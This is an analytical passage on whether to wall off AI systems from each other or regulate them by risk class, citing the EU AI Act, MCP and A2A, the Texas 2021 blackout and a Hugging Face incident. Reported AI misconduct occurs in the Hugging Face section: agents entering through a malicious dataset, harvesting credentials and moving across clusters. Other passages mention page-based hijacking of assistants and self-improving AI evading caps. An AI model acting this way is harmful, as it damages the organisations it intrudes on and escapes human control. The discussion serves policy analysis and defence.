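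These provisions fit common-cause failures better than cascades. If the model behind the city's three products qualified, the AI company would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. But when a wrong figure passes from the bank to the power company and then the hospital, the model may have worked as usual, and no company is responsible for the whole chain. Sanyal and colleagues are right that risk classes leave this gap. Legislators could fill it without giving up the classes, as they did when they added the chapter on models. For instance, they could require operators to find out who relies on their system's output and to warn those users when it is wrong.

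It is too early to judge the risk classes by their results, because the high-risk rules have been postponed. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. One reason was that the technical standards were late, and by October only one was ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, did not change. The chapter on models has applied since August 2025.

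### Whether walls work without forecasts

The most convincing part of the argument is that a wall already in place can stop a failure nobody foresaw. A partition between the bank and the power company would have stopped the false card total whether the cause was a sale, a programming error or a thief. A rule based on assessed risk would have helped only if somebody had guessed that a fraud detector could disrupt a hospital.

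However, the people building a wall still have to predict how failures will travel. Containers do not stop a system from passing on false numbers, and network blocks do not stop people from carrying documents across. If a wall closed every channel, its builders would not need to predict this, but the system behind it could not receive questions or give answers.

Regulators also need prediction to decide whether a wall will do more good than harm. The hospital's agent pays suppliers through the bank, so a wall between them could leave the hospital short of supplies. The wall is a good idea if the bank's AI is more likely to send the hospital false information than the wall is to cause a shortage, but not otherwise. A regulator who refuses to estimate either chance can't tell, and separating every system amounts to assuming that false information is always more likely than a shortage.

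### The comparison with stock markets

Sanyal and colleagues' best example of regulation without forecasts is the stock market. No regulator knows where share prices will be next month, yet markets have rules that work tolerably well. Besides trading halts, the working paper lists margin requirements, settlement periods and limits on exposure. The comparison shows that regulators can manage a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, but these tools all leave the traders connected.

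A margin rule requires traders to put up some of their own money before they take a risk. Suppose a trader buys shares worth 1 million rupees with 200,000 of her own and borrows the rest. If the price falls by 15%, she loses 150,000 and the lender loses nothing. If it falls by 30%, the loss is 300,000, and the lender may have to bear 100,000 of it unless the broker has already demanded more money or sold the shares. The rule limits how much of one trader's losses others have to bear, whatever caused the price to fall. Separating every trader from every other trader would also prevent such losses, but there would no longer be a market.

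Margin rules depend on risk assessment, too. Exchanges generally require more margin for shares whose prices move a lot, and Indian exchanges calculate part of the margin from past movements. They estimate how far a price could move in a day, not whether it will rise or fall. These estimates are sometimes badly wrong, but nobody concludes that all shares should have the same margin, let alone that trading them should be banned.

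These rules create risks of their own. When the whole market falls, many traders have to sell shares at the same time to raise money, which pushes prices lower. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, keep one trader's default from directly hitting another. But because traders share a clearing house, its failure could hurt everyone, so regulators supervise clearing houses closely and make them hold large reserves. In the city, the natural counterpart to a clearing house is the AI company behind the three products.

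AI systems could have something like a margin rule. Suppose the power company normally buys 1,000 megawatt-hours a day, and the bank's false total would lower this to 880. If the rule stopped any single outside source from changing the purchase by more than 3%, the company would still buy 970. The shortage would be 30 megawatt-hours instead of 120, and the feed would stay open. However, the company would buy too much on a day when card spending really had collapsed.

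Sanyal and colleagues accept that the parallel is imperfect, because nothing in a market corresponds to an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Such an AI might well learn to get around a cap or a halt. That is a reason for stronger controls on self-improving systems, including isolation, but hardly for isolating the load forecaster.

### Writing and enforcing the rule

A universal rule has advantages over risk ratings. Companies cannot lobby for a lower risk class, and the rule still covers a system that everyone wrongly believes to be harmless. Sanyal and colleagues expect their approach to be "independent of human-induced bias". But much of the judgement would move from rating systems to deciding what counts as one.

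The European Commission has published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, to help companies find out whether the AI Act applies to them. A rule that separates every system would also need guidelines on where one system ends and the next begins. If developers decide this themselves, the rule gives them an incentive to merge systems. A bank with ten AI systems would need walls between 45 pairs, but it would need none if it merged them into one product, and a fault in one function could then spread through all ten. A vendor could likewise serve a bank, a power company and a hospital from a single platform and call it one system.

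The EU's risk classes mostly give companies a reason to keep harmless functions separate from high-risk ones, because combining them probably subjects the whole product to the strict rules.

Sanyal and colleagues would presumably answer that they also want to prohibit "super-connected" systems. The regulator would then have to decide how many functions are too many. It could instead copy the ring-fence for banks and name activities that must stay apart, such as running a power grid and trading electricity. Either solution might work, but both require a risk assessment, because somebody has to judge which combinations are dangerous.

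An inspector also has to be able to test a wall. One method is to plant a harmless marked record, such as an invented customer, in one system and search for it in the other system's inputs, memory and output. If the record has a chance q of crossing on each attempt, the chance that it never crosses in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So 300 clean attempts are barely enough to rule out a crossing rate of one in a hundred at the usual 95% level, and they cannot rule out one in two hundred. The method also misses slow channels, such as training data, until the next version of the model comes out, and it shows little about whether the wall would stop an agent that actively looks for gaps.

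If the law banned every connection that was not on an approved list, inspectors could check one boundary around each AI system instead of checking every pair of systems. For ten thousand systems, they would have ten thousand boundaries to check rather than almost 50 million pairs, which nobody could inspect.

Ordinary software is harder to deal with. The fraud detector could write its results to a database, an accounting program could send the totals to the power company, and the forecaster could read them there. The false total would still reach the forecaster, even though no AI system was connected to another. The proposal may include other automated systems for this reason, but then the rule would cover a large part of the country's software.

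The regulator's tools could weaken the partitions. Sanyal and colleagues want the regulator to monitor AI systems in real time, with automatic alerts. A service that monitors every system is connected to all of them, so an attacker who took it over might gain a path around the partitions. Links that only carry data out of each system would make the monitoring safer, but they would also block the commands an official needs to send to halt or redirect a system remotely.

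Foreign providers add another difficulty. The EU applies its AI Act to anyone in the world who places an AI system on the EU market (Cooley, 2026). India could do the same and refuse access to companies that do not comply, but inspectors from Delhi would still have trouble examining a data centre in Virginia, where one installation may serve both Indian banks and American hospitals. Sanyal and colleagues intend to prohibit globally integrated AI. If taken literally, this would exclude most of the leading models, because their makers offer the same model almost everywhere. Indian companies would then have fewer models to choose from and would probably share more components.

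A milder rule could require foreign companies to run a separate copy of their AI systems in India. This would protect Indian customers from some outages abroad and give inspectors something to examine, although the copy would have the same faults as the original. The rule would not affect foreign AI systems that are not sold in India and only publish web pages, even though Indian systems can read those pages.

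Any government that adopted universal separation would also soon have to grant exemptions, for example so that the hospital could keep paying its suppliers. For each exemption, it would have to decide that the connection is safe enough or useful enough, so it would be assessing risk again, one case at a time. The rule would still be useful because a company that wanted to connect two systems would have to justify the connection, whereas under a risk-based law the regulator usually has to show that a connection is dangerous. A ban with exemptions may be the most defensible version of the idea for connections where a mistake could be catastrophic, but Sanyal and colleagues do not propose it.

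### Risk levels and shared algorithms in the working paper

Sanyal and colleagues sometimes rely on risk assessment themselves. They would use their own risk levels for sectors and applications to model the whole ecosystem. They also require several people's consent only for "high-risk actions" and especially favor manual overrides in critical infrastructure.

A defender could say that every system needs partitions as a minimum and that risky ones need additional safeguards, just as a building code might require fire doors everywhere and sprinklers only in some buildings. This position is coherent, but a defender who takes it can no longer claim that nobody can assign risks in advance. If a regulator can rate applications well enough to decide which actions need several signatures, and can model how the applications interact, it can use the same model to decide where to put partitions.

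The plan for national algorithms and open training data is harder to reconcile with the fear of systemic failure. If a hundred hospitals replaced their separate scheduling algorithms with one from the national repository, they might have fewer failures on average because outside experts had improved it. But a fault the experts missed could stop scheduling at all hundred at once.

Partitions between the hospitals would not prevent this. The repository may still be worth having, especially if some hospitals keep a different algorithm and the others install updates on different days.

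## What separation costs, and what connection protects

Universal separation would cut links that carry useful work, including some that help to contain failures. Rahul Matthan raised a practical objection in his 2024 Mint column, soon after the working paper appeared. He welcomed the view of AI as a complex adaptive system, supported a specialist regulator, and thought partitions might be sound in principle. But he considered them "virtually impossible to implement" because of how developers had already built AI.

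### Matthan's objection

Matthan argues that developers build AI in layers. Many companies reuse the same general components in the lower layers and customise mostly near the top. They then connect their products through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. Services such as IFTTT and Zapier let people who cannot code make similar links, for instance to copy invoices from emails into a spreadsheet. By the time a regulator orders two systems to be separated, they may share components and be connected by many links that no single company designed. Another of Sanyal and colleagues' principles is to hold one person or company responsible for what an AI product does, which Matthan thinks these shared components and links may make impossible.

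He accepts that governments could still air-gap core systems such as weapons and power grids. But the builders would have to start from scratch, losing many of the benefits of others' work.

Agents fit this description even better than the products of 2024. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a single agent may combine a base model, plug-ins, a search component, a memory of its user and several sub-agents, all from different contributors. A wall between companies' systems could therefore divide a single product. In *Use Assembly Theory to regulate evolving technologies*, Matthan (2025) goes further than in his earlier column. He had long favoured regulation by broad principles, but now doubts that they are enough on their own for technologies so tightly integrated.

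His objection combines dependence on exchanged data with dependence on a shared model, which is much harder to remove. The bank and the power company could stop exchanging card totals tomorrow without changing the model they both use. The load forecast would lose some accuracy, but nobody would have to rebuild anything.

Even an air-gapped system no longer requires training a model from scratch. A grid operator can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it on computers with no outside connection. The copy keeps the original's faults and has no access to live outside data. An operator who also wants protection from those faults may have to train a separate model, and in that case Matthan's warning about cost is right.

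The best reply to him is that a few systems are worth even that price. Sanyal's own examples are extreme ones. In remarks that Swarajya reported, he warned of hostile systems hacking interconnected grids and causing cascading failures, and of autonomous weapons in war. A wall is worth building if

d × L > C,

where d is how much it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster, L is the loss from that disaster and C is the yearly cost of the wall. Suppose that isolating the controls of a national grid costs 2 billion rupees a year and a national blackout would cost 500 billion. The wall pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a blackout by 0.4 percentage points a year. Now suppose that isolating a hospital's scheduling agent costs 20 million rupees a year, and a day of postponed operations costs 50 million. That wall has to prevent two such days every five years, which is a lot to ask of it.

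Matthan could accept this reply with little change to his position, since he says only that isolating core systems is expensive, not that it is never worthwhile. The two sides would still disagree about the hospital, which universal separation would isolate regardless of whether the benefits outweighed the harms. They would also have trouble agreeing on where a core system ends. Treating the load forecaster as part of the grid would cut it off from the outside data that makes it useful, but if it were left outside, a bad forecast could still cause a shortage.

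### Protocols that connect AI systems

Developers now have standard ways to make these connections. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted. A program called an MCP server offers a tool or a source of data, such as a company's calendar, in a format that any AI application supporting the protocol can use. Without a standard, joining ten applications to a hundred tools could take 1,000 pieces of connecting software, one for each pair. A shared standard reduces this to 110, because each application and each tool needs only its own.

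*The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025, with figures updated monthly) reports about 656 million downloads of the two main software kits in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. The official registry listed 64,935 servers, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier. These numbers exaggerate how many people use MCP, because automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly and a listed server may have no users. Even so, MCP is growing fast. In October, developers added more than 16,000 servers that were still listed in mid-November.

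A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result, without a person arranging the exchange. Google launched A2A in April 2025. Its first stable version, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures so that an agent can check whose card it is reading, but these don't protect it from a genuine agent's mistakes.

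More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation hosts the protocol and has good reason to promote it, and a list of backers is weak evidence of daily use. But the foundation also names products in operation. On Huawei phones, the assistant Celia can pass long tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to let phone assistants start messages and calls this way. Google and PayPal are extending A2A to purchases, in which a shopper's agent deals with a merchant's agent from product search to delivery.

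Personal agents can already act across many of their user's accounts. An agent that reads someone's email, changes their calendar and pays a restaurant uses three companies' systems within a minute or two. A universal wall would block more if it separated AI systems from ordinary automated systems as well as from each other, but the Indian proposal is unclear about whether it would.

| Connection | Rule for AI systems only | Rule that includes other automated systems |
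|---|---|---|
| A hospital agent looks up a patient in an ordinary database | Allowed | Banned |
| A phone assistant operates an ordinary taxi app | Allowed | Banned |
| A phone assistant gives a task to an app's own agent | Banned | Banned |
| A shopper's agent buys from a merchant's agent | Banned | Banned |

The narrower rule would leave much of MCP usable, because many MCP servers offer ordinary software, but it would defeat the purpose of A2A, which is to connect distinct agents. The broader rule would leave most agents with nothing to act on.

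Hospitals would lose a great deal under the broader rule. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, review more than 300 studies of medical agents, mainly for imaging. They argue that adding more agents or more elaborate reasoning does not help an agent that cannot reach the image archives, patient records and treatment guidelines it needs. They expect that connecting an agent to such a source would improve it more than spending the same effort on another round of training. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but an agent that advises on a scan without the patient's earlier scans is plainly at a disadvantage.

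### Competition and lock-in

Walls can also protect companies from their competitors. On 15 October 2025, Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, leaving its own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one. Meta readmitted its rivals in March 2026 but charged them a fee that, in the European Commission's preliminary view, had the same effect as the ban. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the investigation ends (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order is based on the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

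A rule separating all AI systems would have required Meta to keep rival assistants off WhatsApp, but Meta could probably have kept its own there by describing the assistant and WhatsApp as one system. The rule would favour any company that owns both a popular service and an AI model, and users who wanted a different assistant would have to leave the service.

The EU, by contrast, is requiring more connection. Its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to features of Android, its phone operating system. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission explained what this means for AI. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), 60% of EU users have an Android device, and rival assistants have only restricted access to key functions. The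 changes, which start to reach users in July 2027, should let a rival assistant act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. From January 2027, a second order requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search. The Indian proposal would forbid such data feeds between AI systems.

The Android order still gives Google some control over rival assistants' access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that five of the most valuable features are restricted, including reading data that apps have stored on the phone and taking control of apps on the user's behalf. Before a rival assistant may use these features, Google or a certifier it approves must confirm that the assistant meets certain conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence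 of serious and immediate harm to users.

This is a real gateway between AI systems, but its obvious flaw is that Google decides whether its own competitors are safe. Wolters Kluwer also objects that conditions like the one on hardening are too vague for the Commission to check, and points out that in an earlier case the Commission told Apple it could not choose which companies to admit. An independent certifier with published tests would be a better gatekeeper.

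Google has appealed against both orders, arguing that they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) adds that Google considers Android open already. The security argument has some merit, because an assistant that can control other apps can do damage in all of them if a malicious web page takes it over, but Google's own assistant, Gemini, could do the same damage.

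Competition also affects how many people one failure reaches. If nearly all Android users rely on Gemini, a bad update reaches nearly all of them, but it reaches fewer if a third switch to assistants with other models. However, each new assistant is one more system that can send false information to the apps it uses. Open standards make switching easier. For example, a company whose hundred tools all support MCP can change its AI model without writing a hundred new connections. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that took over A2A from Google in 2025, lists less dependence on single vendors among that protocol's benefits.

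But the standards are themselves shared components. The MCP guide counts 87 security advisories for the protocol's official software between January and mid-November 2026, 39 of them high or critical. A flaw in a widely used software kit could expose thousands of companies at once, including those that never exchange data with each other.

### Warnings and checks that need a connection

Those advisories also show how connection protects people. Somebody finds a flaw, publishes it, and every company that uses the software can install the correction. The same applies to attacks. Suppose ten hospitals face the same attack on the same day, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. A hospital on its own misses the attack four times out of five. If the hospitals warn each other immediately, the chance that at least one notices and alerts the rest is

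1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

This assumes that the hospitals notice attacks independently. If all ten use the same AI detector, they may well all miss the same attack, and the figure falls back towards 20%. Shared warnings therefore work best between organisations that use different detectors but can alert each other through a common channel.

There is little direct evidence on how much warnings help AI systems with different owners. In encouraging experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some warned agents talked infected ones out of contagious ideas. A strict partition would have prevented those conversations. Hospitals could still warn each other by telephone, but an attack that spreads in seconds would arrive before the warnings.

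AI systems can also check one another's work, and the measurements of this benefit are better. Checks at every hand-off cut the surviving false claims by nearly three quarters in *The Hallucination Snowball*, and agents in *Worse Together* shared a computing budget about four times as well when they could exchange messages. The first result comes from one chain of agents and the second from one task, so they give little evidence of how well a bank's AI could check a power company's.

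Outside information is most useful for finding faults in a system's own data. Suppose the power company's meter software fails and reports that demand in the shopping district has halved. If the bank's card totals show normal spending there, the forecaster has a reason to doubt the meters. Without the bank's feed, it has only the faulty readings. The connection that carried the false total in the original example could also prevent a power shortage.

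For this to work, the two sources have to fail for different reasons. A second AI model that has learned the same mistakes adds little. Kohli's nine judges, for example, provided about as much information as two independent votes. The bank's card records and the power company's meters are a better pair because they measure different things with different equipment.

### Texas in February 2021

Most of Texas has its own power grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Utilities there have largely avoided links across state lines since the 1930s, mainly to avoid federal regulation. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across the south-central United States, and grid operators had to cut off customers to prevent a complete collapse. The table gives the figures from *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by the Federal Energy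 Regulatory Commission (FERC).

| Grid operator | Largest cut in demand | Duration of the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 20,000 megawatts | Nearly three days |
| Southwest Power Pool | 2,700 megawatts | About five hours |
| Southern part of the Midcontinent operator, MISO | 700 megawatts | Over two hours |

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Most of the deaths were connected to the power cuts, and the causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

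S&P Global (2021) reports that links between the Southwest Power Pool and MISO spared their customers blackouts as large as those in Texas. ERCOT's links to the Southwest Power Pool and Mexico could carry only 1,200 megawatts, or 6% of the demand it had to cut at the worst point. The American Council on Renewable Energy estimated that each additional 1,000 megawatts of transmission capacity to the Tennessee Valley Authority's system would have saved Texas consumers nearly $1 billion. The council represents companies that would benefit from new power lines, so its estimate warrants some caution.

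More links would probably have shortened the cuts but not prevented them. ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for more than two days, nearly half of its record winter demand. Another 5,000 megawatts of links would still have left it 15,000 short at the worst point, even if the neighbours had been able to fill them. The neighbours were short of power too, because of the same cold. According to FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations*, the official inquiry's main lessons for preventing a repeat were about coordination and preparing equipment for cold weather. This was largely a common-cause failure, the kind in which help from neighbours is least reliable because they have the same problem.

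Five thousand megawatts would still have restored a quarter of the lost supply. It might also have helped operators rotate the cuts among neighbourhoods, which they struggled to do. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that fuelled power stations. An AI operator who disconnects systems in an emergency could make the same mistake without a list of which systems depend on which.

The one advantage of isolation was that a complete collapse of the Texan grid would not have spread to its neighbours, because its few links to them use direct current, as Quebec's did in 2003. More links of this kind could have brought in more power without giving up that protection. The same design would suit hospitals that want to take each other's patients when a scheduling agent fails. Each hospital could tell the others how many free places it has without letting their agents change its bookings.

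### Hugging Face's backup model

Hugging Face needed a backup in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its computers. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend. Better partitions between the clusters might have contained the agents, and Hugging Face has since introduced stricter controls on what may run on the clusters.

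Connections inside the company helped it find the attack. An AI system sorted through security data from different sources, and only the combination of signals revealed the attackers. If each source had been behind a strict wall, the AI system could not have compared them.

Hugging Face then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and showed the sequence of events, which credentials the attackers had touched, and which of their actions were decoys. None of the attackers' data or the stolen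 credentials left the company's systems.

The time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate. It compares AI analysis with the usual methods, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 did better than the commercial models would have done without their guardrails. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the lesson drawn from this episode. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that its business is built on open-source AI and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restricting open models. Delangue told Fortune that in the middle of an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", but a model that never refuses would also be useful to attackers. Hugging Face is more measured in its disclosure, which says that the episode is no argument against safety measures on commercial models.

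This case supports arguments both for and against partitions. The backup worked because it was separate from the commercial providers and their rules, and because it kept sensitive data isolated. But Hugging Face could use it only because another company had published the model for anyone to download. The case mainly supports having a different model ready. Switching between the commercial models Hugging Face tried would not have been enough, because their guardrails had the same effect.

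Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a local model before they need one. The consultancy EY's *When AI breaks containment, can we still control the response?* recommends a mix of commercial, open-weight and local models, though it offers no measurements and warns that local models are not inherently safer. A small hospital may find it too expensive to keep a large model ready for emergencies. Several hospitals could share one, which would be cheaper but would add another component they all depend on.

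### Strong walls around a few functions

One compromise would be to isolate the few functions whose failure could be disastrous and let everything else connect through gateways. In the city, the isolated functions might be the software that operates the grid's switches and the machines that keep patients alive. They could send readings out over one-way links, but no outside AI system could send them commands. The fraud detector, the load forecaster and the scheduling agent would stay connected, with limits. For example, the hospital's agent could pay known suppliers up to a fixed amount, and the forecaster could use the card totals as long as they changed its estimate only slightly.

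Isolating only a few systems would be far less disruptive than separating all of them. Completely isolating three of thirty AI systems rules out 84 of the 435 possible connections and still allows 351. Most of those 351 will never be needed, so the number of gateways to build and inspect is much smaller.

The Texas and Hugging Face cases both suggest that before a regulator isolates a function, its owner should also show that the function can run alone for as long as an emergency might last, and that the staff have a tested backup.

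Sanyal and colleagues would object that a list of critical functions amounts to a risk rating. The fraud detector would not be on the list, although it started the cascade that postponed forty operations. A gateway would also let through any wrong number that looked plausible. They could add that many companies would probably buy the same gateway software, so a single flaw could open many walls at once. The Agentic AI Foundation already hosts one such product, agentgateway. Limiting how far outside data may change a decision partly answers these objections, because the limit works even when nobody suspects the source. The regulator could also require the most important gateways to use different software. But some unexpected failures would still get through, as Sanyal and colleagues predicted.

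Matthan would have different complaints. The isolated functions would fall behind as others improved, and their owners would pay for separate versions of tools that everyone else shared. He thinks people can no longer keep up with the machines they are supposed to oversee, so a gateway that waits for a person's approval would often be too slow. A gateway also doesn't establish who is responsible when a payment goes wrong after passing through four companies' software. And a list of critical functions written this year may be out of date next year, once agents have made connections that nobody planned.

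The two sides would probably also disagree about whether companies should have to justify connections or regulators should have to justify bans. A selective rule could divide the burden by requiring the regulator to justify each function it adds to the list of isolated functions, and the owner of a listed function to justify every link to it.
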